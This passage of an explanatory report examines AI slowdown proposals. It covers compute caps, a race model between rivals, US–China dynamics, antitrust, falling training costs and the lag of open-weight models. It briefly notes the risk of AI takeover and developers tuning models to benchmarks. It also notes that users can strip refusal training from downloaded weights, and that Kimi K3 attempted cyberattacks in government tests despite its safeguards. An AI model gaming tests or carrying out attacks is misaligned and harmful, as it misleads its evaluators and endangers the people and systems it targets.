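The last row comes from the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), where "intelligence explosion" means a period of extremely fast progress as AI improves itself. All the estimates come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so they are not independent evidence. Lifland assumes that the longer waiting period begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he admits is generous.

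Of these measures, only the compute cap comes close to gaining the year or two Amodei hoped for. Larsen and Dean think that even a year would probably be too little to prevent AI from taking over, and they would use it to negotiate something more lasting. Amodei defends the six weeks as "very substantial" in a race where American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. Six weeks could indeed be a large part of a company's lead, but giving them up does little to change when somebody builds a dangerous system. Häggström now thinks his comparison to a car slowing to 50 kilometres an hour in fog was too generous to Amodei, and that the car is slowing only to 85.

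### Pacing as a game between two rivals

A company or country that slows down alone may lose to a rival. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help show when that fear is justified.

Suppose two rivals can each pace or race. Advanced AI will produce benefits worth 100 units, but a disaster would destroy all of them for both sides. The risk of disaster is 10% if both pace, 30% if only one races and 40% if both race. Rivals who make the same choice split the benefits equally. If only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Multiplying each share by the chance of avoiding disaster gives the following payoffs, with side A's first:

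| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 45, 45 | 14, 56 |
| **A races** | 56, 14 | 30, 30 |

If B paces, A gets 56 by racing and 45 by pacing. If B races, A gets 30 by racing and 14 by pacing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 30 each, although each would get 45 if both paced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

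If two companies are in the same country, its government could penalize either one for racing. A penalty worth more than 16 units would make pacing the better choice for each company, whatever the other did. No one can impose such a penalty on both the United States and China.

But two countries need not be in a prisoner's dilemma. Let *s* be the percentage of the benefits that a side gets by racing alone. With these risks, racing against a rival that paces yields 0.7*s*, which beats the 45 each side gets when both pace only if *s* is above about 64. Pacing against a rival that races yields 0.7(100 − *s*), which beats the 30 each side gets when both race if *s* is below about 57. Between 57 and 64, each side does best by copying the other, so both will pace if each can trust the other to do so. Below 57, pacing is the better choice even if the other side races.

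The game's numbers are invented, and real governments may also care about beating each other for its own sake. Still, the game shows why it is worth finding out how much a country would gain by racing while its rival slowed down.

### Would China pull ahead?

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that China would gain less from a US slowdown than people fear. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. As AI takes over more of the research, that compute lets American companies run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. It also lets them put more AI to work in the economy and, if necessary, the military. On this view, America's main advantage is its stock of chips rather than a few months' lead in research, and it would still have the chips after a slowdown.

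Parrack also considers ways the advantage could fail. China might pool its chips in one national project while American companies kept theirs separate, or export controls on chips might break down. The ratio would matter less if American companies slowed down for years while China caught up in chips.

Slowing American companies may also slow Chinese companies. Chinese developers can train their models on the answers of stronger American models, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues point out that a slowdown would leave them less capable models to learn from. They would also have worse models and algorithms to steal. China would therefore gain less by not slowing down, but it would still gain something, because Chinese companies do their own research and depend less on copying as they approach the frontier. This argument supports a slowdown of months much better than one of many years. Lifland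 thinks many years are necessary and that the American lead is nowhere near that long, so he concludes that the United States will probably need an agreement with China.

There is little evidence about what China would do. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI publicly supported him within a day. According to Parekh, neither Washington nor Beijing took up the call. The White House pushed back against it, as Goertzel (2026) recounts in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*. China had little reason to commit to a slowdown that the US government had not endorsed, so its silence is weak evidence of how it would respond to an official American offer.

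During a Chinese state visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. A hotline would not oblige either country to slow down, but it could help indirectly, because a government's willingness to race depends on how dangerous it thinks racing is. In the game, a side that believes racing alone carries a 30% risk of disaster would need to get 64% of the benefits for racing against a pacing rival to be worthwhile. If it believes the risk is 15%, it would need only 53%. News of serious accidents in the other country might correct a government that underestimates the risk, provided it believes the reports.

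The larger disagreement is about who should move first. Amodei wants American companies to slow down while the United States seeks an agreement and keeps its controls on chip exports. Lifland would have the United States pause research on AI capabilities as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing anyway, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it. His plan risks the worst outcome for the United States, pausing while China races, for a while. That makes sense only if the American lead is long enough that the United States would still be ahead afterward. The risk would be smaller if each country could check on the other.

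### Regulatory capture and antitrust

Some critics suspect that the companies asking for these rules mainly want to protect themselves through regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its regulation to suit its own interests. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of this. Anthropic, which has been worth over a trillion dollars since it went public in November 2026, can afford evaluators and lawyers that a small competitor cannot.

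The critics' best evidence is a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated among lawmakers and that leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and says it might even make dangerous releases legally harder to stop. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, it would apply only where at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, and would in effect make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model. This suggests that commercial interests influenced Anthropic's proposals, but the draft's fault is that it requires too little of large companies, not that it burdens small ones.

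Amodei's November proposals are harder to explain as self-protection. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that he says obeying an AI law should not shield a company from lawsuits. Legislators can also exempt small companies, as SB 27 does with its $1 billion threshold.

The form of the rule also affects competition. If every large developer may use 15% of its compute for capabilities, the company with the most compute can still use the most, so a cap tends to preserve the existing ranking. A waiting period should set the leader back more, because its rivals can catch up while its best model is barred from research. A legislator worried about regulatory capture therefore has some reason to prefer waiting periods, even though the AI Futures Project estimates that a strict compute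 cap would provide more time.

Antitrust law creates a different problem, because it generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. An agreement by AI companies to improve their models more slowly could look very much like that, and a good motive may not protect them. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers, rejecting its argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. Amodei says that some of the coordination he wants is "legally challenging" and will need government support.

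Companies have safer options than agreeing with one another to slow down. Each can slow down on its own, as Anthropic did with its six-week delay, though it then bears the losses alone. They can also jointly ask Congress for a law, because American courts generally protect lobbying even when the law would reduce competition. If Congress then set the pace by law, the companies would not need such an agreement. Until it does, the companies that publicly supported a slowdown in September have to be careful about arranging one together.

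## How fast the cost of building a given AI system falls

The cost of building an AI system of a given ability has fallen quickly, as the objection from cheap hardware assumes. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that training a program to label photographs from a standard collection with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The computing for OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of that.

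Such falls happen because chips do more calculation per dollar and because developers find ways to reach the same performance with less calculation, which researchers call algorithmic progress. The objection covers only the first cause.

### What a dollar buys in chips

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, divided the total rated performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by what buyers paid for them, adjusted for inflation. Across 24 kinds of chip, performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, a rate that doubles it every 1.7 years. Growth was only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then jumped as buyers switched to Blackwell, a new generation of chips from Nvidia, which dominates the market.

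Most of the gain came from faster chips, not lower prices. Nvidia's H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and still cost about $26,000 in 2025. The newer GB300 costs around 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, but it is about 200 times as powerful. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern over nearly two decades. Performance at the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI doubled every 1.43 years, while release prices doubled about every five. Together these imply roughly 40% more performance per dollar each year, which is within Epoch AI's interval. Calculation gets cheaper while the best chips get more expensive, so a developer with little money may have to rent them.

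Developers probably gain somewhat less than 49% in practice. Epoch AI used the speeds in manufacturers' specifications, which a chip can reach only if its memory supplies data quickly enough. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory size and speed doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years.

### Measuring algorithmic progress

Researchers can only infer how fast methods improve, by comparing how capable different models are with how much compute went into them. Companies often keep the amount of compute secret.

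The simplest approach is to choose a level of ability and track the least compute anyone has needed to reach it. Aaron Scher did this for models released between 2023 and 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. The compute needed fell 60-fold a year by one way of averaging his results, and 16-fold by the median. The trend at each level rests on only a handful of models, so one outlier can change the estimate enormously. At one level, the estimated fall was about 30,000-fold a year.

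*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) instead used a statistical model in which each AI model has a single capability, *C*, and each benchmark, or standard test, has a single difficulty, *D*. An AI model scores 50% when *C* equals *D*, nearly 100% when *C* is much higher and nearly zero when it is much lower. Fitting this to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models put them all on one scale, even those that had never taken the same test. The estimated capability was 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5.

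They then related capability to training compute *F*:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* measures how much a model improves with extra compute, and *b* measures how good the developer's methods are. The estimate of *k* comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta had trained several sizes within each generation in the same way. The average value of *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Raising e to the power 0.297/0.168 gives about six, so each year developers needed about a sixth as much compute as the year before to reach a given capability.

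Epoch AI's central figure of six depends heavily on *k*. Using the first generation of Llama alone would give 5, the second 4, and the third 20. Statistical error widens the range to between 1, which means no progress, and 50.

Barnett reports published estimates that the compute needed to build a given AI system falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. The estimates differ partly in what they include. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of pretraining alone, while Scher also counted improvements in later training and the savings from learning from other models' answers. Ho and colleagues left out models that they knew had learned this way. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also arrives at about three, by taking the fall in the price of running open-weight models and dividing out the improvement in hardware. All the estimates based on benchmarks could overstate progress if developers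 increasingly tune their models to the tests.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who led the Rosetta Stone study, guesses that the true figure is about 10 when all stages of training are included, with an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 50. He also suspects that much of the gain comes from better training data, which would make "algorithmic progress" a poor name for it.

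### A thousandfold fall in cost

The two trends combine in a short formula:

cost(*t*) = cost(0) / (*h* × *a*)^*t*

Suppose performance per dollar improves by a factor of *h* each year and the compute needed falls by a factor of *a*. With *h* at 1.49 and *a* at 6, a training run costs about a ninth as much each year. OpenAI reportedly spent up to $100 million on training GPT-4. At that rate, a thousandfold fall to $100,000 takes *t* = ln 1,000 / ln(*h* × *a*) years, or about 3.2 years.

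| Algorithmic progress (*a*) | Years if chips improve by 49% a year | Years if chips stop improving |
|---|---|---|
| None (1) | 17 | Never |
| 3 times less compute a year | 4.6 | 6.3 |
| 6 times | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| 60 times | 1.5 | 1.7 |

Better software accounts for most of the fall in cost that the objection attributes to hardware. At the central estimate, a halt in chip improvement today would delay the $100,000 version by about eight months, while a halt in software improvement would delay it by 14 years. Keeping chips expensive would therefore probably do little to answer the objection. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so the formula implies that a $100,000 training run could match it by about the middle of 2026.

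The formula treats *a* as the same at every scale, which may be wrong. An earlier study estimated that training methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for that gain by training small models with and without the period's main innovations. The innovations they tested explained less than a tenfold improvement. Adding other researchers' estimates for innovations they had not tested brought the total to less than 100-fold, or about 1.5-fold a year.

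Most of the missing gain seems to appear only in large training runs. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, needed about 6 times less compute than an older design in a tiny run, and 26 times less in a run 30 times larger. If future innovations behave the same way, each further reduction will be harder to get once a system already takes little compute to train, and a thousandfold fall will take longer than the table suggests. But the evidence for this is thin, because Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from very small runs to ones about 100,000 times larger and did not run experiments on better data or the later stages of training.

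The $100,000 would also pay only for the final training run. AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, many of which fail. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), even MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese companies that can copy ideas from the leaders, spend much more on experiments than on final runs. Staff are expensive too. A junior research scientist at OpenAI or Anthropic earns about $350,000 a year, more than three times the cost of the hypothetical run. Both companies also spend billions of dollars on data, including the practice environments in which models learn by trial and error.

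Salaries do not fall ninefold a year, but a latecomer can save on experiments by following a method that someone else has already tested. One small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But the leading companies now publish much less. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. The number of people able to build a given system therefore grows more slowly than the formula implies.

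### Hardware prices in 2026

Epoch AI's chip figures stop at the end of 2025. In 2026 hardware became more expensive, mainly because memory was scarce. Retail prices for graphics cards rose 44% between July and late November, according to Voltgrid News' *GPU Prices Rose 6% in November* (2026). The RTX 5090, a top consumer card, cost about $6,730 even after a small fall in November.

Large buyers also paid more. Ferreira (2026) reported in *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* that some makers of AI servers raised their prices by up to 45% months after customers had signed contracts. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* that Nvidia's biggest customers have learned that servers with its chips will cost over 15% more from early 2027.

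The AI boom is a main cause of the shortage. *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (Martin, 2026) quotes Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, on "extreme pricing conditions in memory". Kress said that customers' forecasts implied sales would double next year, but that Nvidia expected them to grow only about 70% because its suppliers could not keep up. Some buyers were waiting up to a year for their systems.

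Some signs suggest the shortage could ease. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of servers. But that week the rental price of the B200, a Blackwell chip, rose 4.7% to $9.52 an hour, while that of the more powerful B300 fell 5.7%, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that price, $100,000 would rent 64 B200s for about a week.

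The objector's first premise, that hardware keeps getting cheaper, was therefore false for many buyers in 2026. This makes little difference to the cost of training a given system. A 44% price rise cancels nearly a year's improvement in chips, but at the central estimate, improvements in chips and methods together offset it in two months. A shortage can delay a developer for longer if nobody will sell or rent it the chips. Higher prices may also deter people who only want to run a finished model, but that cost is separate from the cost of training.

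### The access effect and the performance effect

Cheaper training helps rich developers as well as poor ones. More developers can afford to reach a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Each developer can also reach a higher level for the same money, which they call the performance effect.

They illustrate this with a large company, a smaller one and an individual, each with a fixed budget. At first none of them can build a model with some new capability. As training gets cheaper, the large company manages it, then the smaller one, and finally the individual. By then the large company has moved on to capabilities that the other two cannot yet afford.

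Leading AI developers have increased their budgets as costs have fallen, because lower costs make a large training run more rewarding. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth in compute for the largest training runs at about fivefold a year. Epoch AI points out that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while methods were improving rapidly.

Effective compute is compute adjusted for better methods. By a rough calculation using the central estimate, a small developer with a fixed budget gets about 9 times as much of it each year, while a leader whose training compute grows fivefold each year gets 30 times as much. If the small developer starts with a thousandth of the leader's compute, it reaches the leader's present level in 3.2 years. It needs 6.3 years to reach the level the leader will reach in two, a delay of 4.3 years. The small developer eventually gets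 each capability, but the delay grows with each one. This growth can't continue indefinitely, because no company can keep increasing its spending fivefold every year.

The gap can also close because performance has little room left to improve. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and larger budgets have barely improved them since.

Both effects matter for pacing because new dangers will usually appear first at a few rich companies that a government can easily find, which gives other people some time to prepare before the capability spreads. Slowing only the leaders shortens that time. If the leader in the example took three years to reach the next level instead of two, the danger would appear a year later, but the small developer would still reach that level after 6.3 years. The warning period would shrink from 4.3 years to 3.3. This assumes that the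 small developer's progress does not depend on the leader's.

### Dangers with a threshold and contests without one

Some capabilities matter only up to a point. Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so someone who only wants to beat people at chess gains nothing from a stronger program. But in a match between two programs, the stronger one still has the advantage.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, turned this distinction into mathematics. Let *P*(*C*) be performance with effective compute *C*. With the growth rates above, and if both developers started level, the gap between leader and follower after *t* years would be

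*P*(30^*t* × *C*) − *P*(9^*t* × *C*)

If performance has an upper limit, as a test score does, both performance levels approach it and the gap between them eventually shrinks to nothing. Without a limit, the gap generally lasts unless performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow.

Whether a cheap model is good enough at a given skill depends on what the user wants. If a programmer wants an AI agent to complete one-hour tasks reliably, an expensive model offers little more once cheap ones succeed nearly every time. But a programmer who wants to hand over the longest task possible will always prefer the leading developer's model.

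A model that can guide a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon may be about as dangerous as a somewhat better one. When the danger depends on a fixed threshold like this, limiting a developer's compute only delays when they cross it. At the central estimate, cutting their compute to a tenth delays them by about a year, compared with 18 months if *a* is 3 and six months if *a* is 60. A year would be enough for some of the safety work that Amodei wants to do, but many more people will be able to train the model in later years.

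Other dangers have no obvious threshold. Someone attacking computer networks benefits from hitting more targets, working faster and adapting to what the defenders do. A developer with ten times the compute may stay ahead indefinitely. Limits on compute can then preserve that lead, which helps if the leader is defending.

The theorem describes what happens in the long run, but not how long that takes. Even where the gap must eventually close, it normally widens first, and the followers may need many years to catch up, or longer if the leaders keep their best methods secret. Two people who accept the mathematics can also disagree about policy because one is worried about biological weapons and the other about a military contest between states.

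### Learning from the leaders' models

Distillation means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains the cheaper model to imitate its answers. The cheaper model can learn from worked solutions that it could not have produced itself. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of an older language model, BERT, with 3% of the compute used to train the original.

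Distillation can require little text by the standards of the field. *Keeping up with the GPTs* estimates about four billion tokens (words or pieces of words) for distilling R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling from its Claude models, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from them.

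Smaller models gain less from distillation. R1 scored 71.5% on a test of difficult science questions, while a distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Distilled models can also do better on popular tests than on other work. Some reasoning skills seem to require large-scale trial and error as well as good examples.

Ho, who also wrote *Keeping up with the GPTs*, estimates that distillation cuts the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold. This helps the followers, but probably not enough to make up for their smaller compute budgets. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The followers can also copy ideas, and several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. But the leaders can copy the followers' ideas too, so copying does less to close the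 gap.

Distillation may also inflate the fastest estimates of algorithmic progress, because the reported cost of a distilled model usually leaves out the cost of training its teacher. Part of Scher's 60-fold fall may therefore depend on another developer having already paid to train the teacher. A follower can use distillation to reach the frontier more cheaply, but it cannot count on the same saving when going beyond it.

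A slowdown at the frontier would leave followers everywhere, not just in China, with less to copy. They could still use the leaders' existing models to train their own, though, so the cost of matching those models would keep falling. Ho thinks many of the most notable innovations have come from the companies with the most compute, but nobody has measured how much of *a* depends on them. If a slowdown reduced *a* from 6 to 3, the thousandfold fall would take 4.6 years instead of 3.2, delaying even people outside a regulator's reach by about 17 months.

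## Running downloaded models on cheap hardware

People who could never afford to train a model can download one that someone else has trained. What they can do with it depends on how much hardware the model needs to run and how far the models that fit on their machines lag behind the frontier.

### Why running a model takes so little computing

For each token a model produces, the computer does about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about six per weight for each token of training text, because the computer must also work out how to adjust the weights. But training takes more computation mainly because of the amount of text. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-235B took 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The model is a mixture of experts, which means it uses only some of its weights for each token, in this case 22 billion of 235 billion.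 At six operations for each of those 22 billion weights, the estimate implies about 36 trillion tokens of training text.

Generating a 1,000-token answer takes 2 × 22 billion × 1,000 operations, or 4.4 × 10¹³ FLOP. A chip that does 100 trillion operations a second could do that arithmetic in under half a second, but it would need about 1,500 years to train the model. Developers of frontier models use tens of thousands of chips to finish training in months, while running a downloaded model takes only enough chips to hold it in memory.

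This means each answer takes little computation, but a billion answers take a lot. Training Qwen3-235B took as much computation as 110 billion answers of that length, and a company with a billion users would reach that total once each had asked 110 questions. Running a model on that scale still requires data centres.

### What fits in memory

At home, people usually run out of memory before they run out of computing power. The chip has to read the weights it uses for every token, so they need to be in fast memory. The space they take up is

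memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

where "parameter" is another word for a weight. Developers commonly store each one in 16 bits, which is two bytes. Users can compress a model by rounding its weights to fewer bits, at some cost in accuracy.

| Model size | 16 bits (2 bytes) | 8 bits (1 byte) | 4 bits (half a byte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion parameters | 60 GB | 30 GB | 15 GB |
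| 1 trillion parameters | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB |

An RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory. The smaller model fits comfortably only at four bits, because the card must also hold the conversation so far. Even at four bits, the larger model would fill 16 cards, which would cost about $108,000 at November's price. Slower memory is cheaper. In *Are local LLMs worth it?*, Hegghammer (2026) puts the cost of hardware for the largest open models at £30,000 to £40,000.

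Real files can be bigger than the formula predicts. *The LLM Time Machine* lists a four-bit model with 72 billion parameters at 41 GB, where the formula gives 36. The conversation can also take up more memory than people expect. In *Experiences with local models for coding*, Böckeler (2026) ran a model with 80 billion parameters on a laptop with 64 GB of memory. It completed a small programming task in two and a half minutes, then crashed when she sent another message. A mixture of experts doesn't solve this memory problem, because the machine has to hold all the weights even though it uses only some for each token.

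The models that fit on a given machine have improved quickly. According to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), Apple's largest laptop had 128 GB of memory in both May 2024 and May 2026, but the best open model it could run went from 10 to 47 on an index of AI ability. The later model fits only with heavy compression. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, looked at more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed to reach one particular score had fallen about tenfold in a year. As with training, most of this improvement came from software.

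### How far open models are behind closed ones

The usual way to measure an open model's lag is to find the first closed model that scored at least as high and count the time between the two releases. By this method, *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Zhipu AI released in June 2026, 3.4 months behind. GLM-5.2 scored 51, the same as GPT-5.4, but the best closed model at the time scored 60. The lag measures only the time since GPT-5.4's release, so closing the remaining nine points may take longer.

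Several organisations measured the lag in 2026. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists its results on narrower tests. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, included tests that developers could not have seen. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, tested hacking skills in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

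| Tester | What it tested | Open-weight model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General ability | Average of the best since January | 4 |
| CAISI, May | General ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| CAISI, on a June model | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| AISI, July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, September | Reasoning about furniture assembly | Best available | About 7 |
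| Epoch AI, October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 |

There is no clear trend in how far open models lag behind. On Epoch AI's general index, the lag was about three months in October 2025 and has grown slightly since. For hacking, AISI found that the lag has shrunk from the 6 to 10 months seen through most of 2025.

The lag also depends on the skill. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, beat the best American models at building the visible parts of websites. A week after the release, UK AISI and CAISI published joint tests of its hacking ability. The strongest closed models took full control of the target program in 20 of 41 tasks on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, though it completed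 the attack in one of ten attempts.

Particle physicists have reached different conclusions about open models, probably because they use them for different work. *Archi* (2026) describes an assistant that finds relevant material and answers questions for people who operate the CMS detector at CERN. The best open model did as well as a closed one about four months older. But *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026) calls open models "qualitatively less useful" for general work in theoretical physics, and cites a rule of thumb that they are six months to a year behind.

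### How far one graphics card is behind the frontier

All the models in the table are too big for a gaming card, so people who run models at home are further behind the frontier. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that one RTX 5090 gaming card could run models matching the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74% on a test of difficult science questions, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%. The lag of 6 to 12 months is still Epoch AI's latest figure for consumer hardware. The card cost under $2,500 then and costs more than two and a half times as much now.

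People who used small models in 2026 describe a longer lag. Hegghammer, an academic who bought two used graphics cards with a total of 48 GB of memory, wrote in October that the best model the cards could run at a decent speed was stronger than any ChatGPT model from before 2025. That suggests a lag of up to 22 months. He thinks the model could do about 70% of the tasks he gives to AI agents, but he almost never uses it, partly because he can't tell beforehand which tasks those are.

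Osman (2026) forecasts in *The Desktop Frontier* that in roughly 18 months a single RTX 5090 will run a model as capable as GLM-5.2. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable as a closed model from December 2025, so around the end of 2027 the card would run models about as capable as a closed model from two years earlier. Osman promotes running AI at home and has no obvious reason to be pessimistic about it.

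Böckeler, a software engineer, found small models "very far away" from larger ones at carrying out programming tasks on their own. But one of her colleagues does almost all his coding with a 35-billion-parameter model, though he stresses the need to check its work. Quesma described a web page made by a 27-billion-parameter model as unremarkable by frontier standards but already practical. These are a few personal accounts, mostly about programming, rather than measurements, but they suggest that one to two years is a better guess than six months for demanding work.

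### Why benchmarks make the gap look smaller

Developers can train their models for public tests. DeepSeek's V4 Pro looked about two months behind the frontier on the benchmarks the company chose to report, but was eight months behind on CAISI's tests, some of which were not public. Epoch AI warned in 2025 that developers of small models were especially likely to tune them to particular benchmarks.

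Near the top of a test, a small difference in scores can also mean a large difference in failure rates. *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool* compares a 27-billion-parameter model that scored 77.2% on a programming benchmark with Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 88.6%. The small model failed twice as often, on 22.8% of the tasks compared with 11.4% for Opus, though some people conclude from the scores that it is only about 12% behind.

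Small differences in accuracy also compound over a long task. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from an error, it will finish a 50-step task about 61% of the time. At 95% per step, it will finish about 8% of the time. *AgentFloor* (2026) found that a small open model, Gemma 4 26B, roughly matched GPT-5 on simple tasks with software tools. It did worse when it had to respect several constraints over 8 to 12 steps, although GPT-5 passed only 10% of those tasks.

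Home users also run models under worse conditions than testers do. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on data-centre chips, while home users often use a compressed copy with little memory to spare. Böckeler gave one model the same task seven times on a laptop with 48 GB of memory, and it failed five times. On a laptop with 64 GB and the same settings, it failed once, and she could not explain why.

Some errors favour open models, but AISI thinks its own tests slightly underestimate them, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from each one.

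### The falling price of running a model

People who can't fit a large open model on their own machines can pay a company to run it for them. *The Price of Progress* tracks the cost of reaching a given score on several benchmarks between April 2024 and late 2025. It uses the cost of running the whole test because newer models often cost less per token but use more tokens. That cost fell by a factor of five to ten a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost $10 to $40 in two years.

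On the science questions, the price of achieving a score in the highest range fell 31-fold a year, while the price for the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. But the total cost of running the benchmarks stayed level or rose, because developers kept releasing larger models that reason for longer.

Open models are often the cheapest way to get all but the newest capabilities. AISI estimated that one long simulated cyberattack costs $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Hegghammer now does most of his work on hosted open models.

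Regulators can find a hosting company, and the company can ban customers and block requests, which nobody can do on a private machine. But the company Hegghammer uses promises never to store conversations. This protects his privacy, but it would also leave investigators with little evidence if another customer misused a model.

### What small models can already do

Puri, of the research organisation RAND, also studied how much hardware a harmful campaign would need. Puri took real cases, including automated disinformation about Brexit and a fraud that cost a company millions of dollars, and listed the text, images and audio each would require. Puri then measured the computing needed to make these with models of under 30 billion parameters, and repeated the calculation with many different assumptions about details such as message length.

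Under most assumptions, one Apple M2 Ultra or one V100, an old Nvidia data-centre chip, provided enough computing power. US export controls covered neither chip. Ten used V100s, which together cost a few thousand dollars, provided more than the highest estimate of what any campaign needed.

This shows that criminals could afford to make the material, but not that the campaigns would succeed. Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved that models of this size are good enough, but cites other experiments to suggest they are. In one, models with as few as seven billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. In others, people recognised fake faces or voices only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A fraudster also needs victims and a way to get paid. The original campaigns ran without today's models, so the likely effect of the models is to reduce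 the labour such campaigns need.

A stricter limit on compute would not help much. The ordinary uses of AI that Puri measured, including predicting protein shapes and transcribing customer service calls, all needed more computing than any of the harmful campaigns. A limit low enough to stop the campaigns would therefore block those uses too. Slowing frontier development would not help much either, because people already have the models needed for such campaigns. But fraud and disinformation are not the main reason Amodei wants to slow AI, and nobody has yet shown that small models can run a swarm of agents capable of taking over the internet.

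### Why a release cannot be undone

A developer that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, improve its filters, ban users or withdraw the model, much as U.S. Robots kept control of the robots it leased. A developer that publishes the weights gives up this control permanently, as AISI points out. It cannot delete the copies on other people's computers or find out how many there are.

The safeguards do not restrict people who have the weights either. Someone who downloads the model can run it without the developer's filters and monitors. The downloaded model is still trained to refuse harmful requests, but that training is stored in the weights, which the user can change. AISI says that people can often reverse this kind of training easily.

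Some open models are released with weak safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in the joint British and American tests. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models used for comparison. Open models can already do real damage. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each.

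Honest users benefit from the same permanence, since nobody can alter or withdraw a model they depend on. They can also keep their data on their own machines, and some safety research requires access to the weights. A government that regretted a release could still order hosting companies to stop offering the model. This would put a trillion-parameter model out of most people's reach, but would do little to stop people from running one that fits on a gaming graphics card.

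### Whether open release slows the leaders

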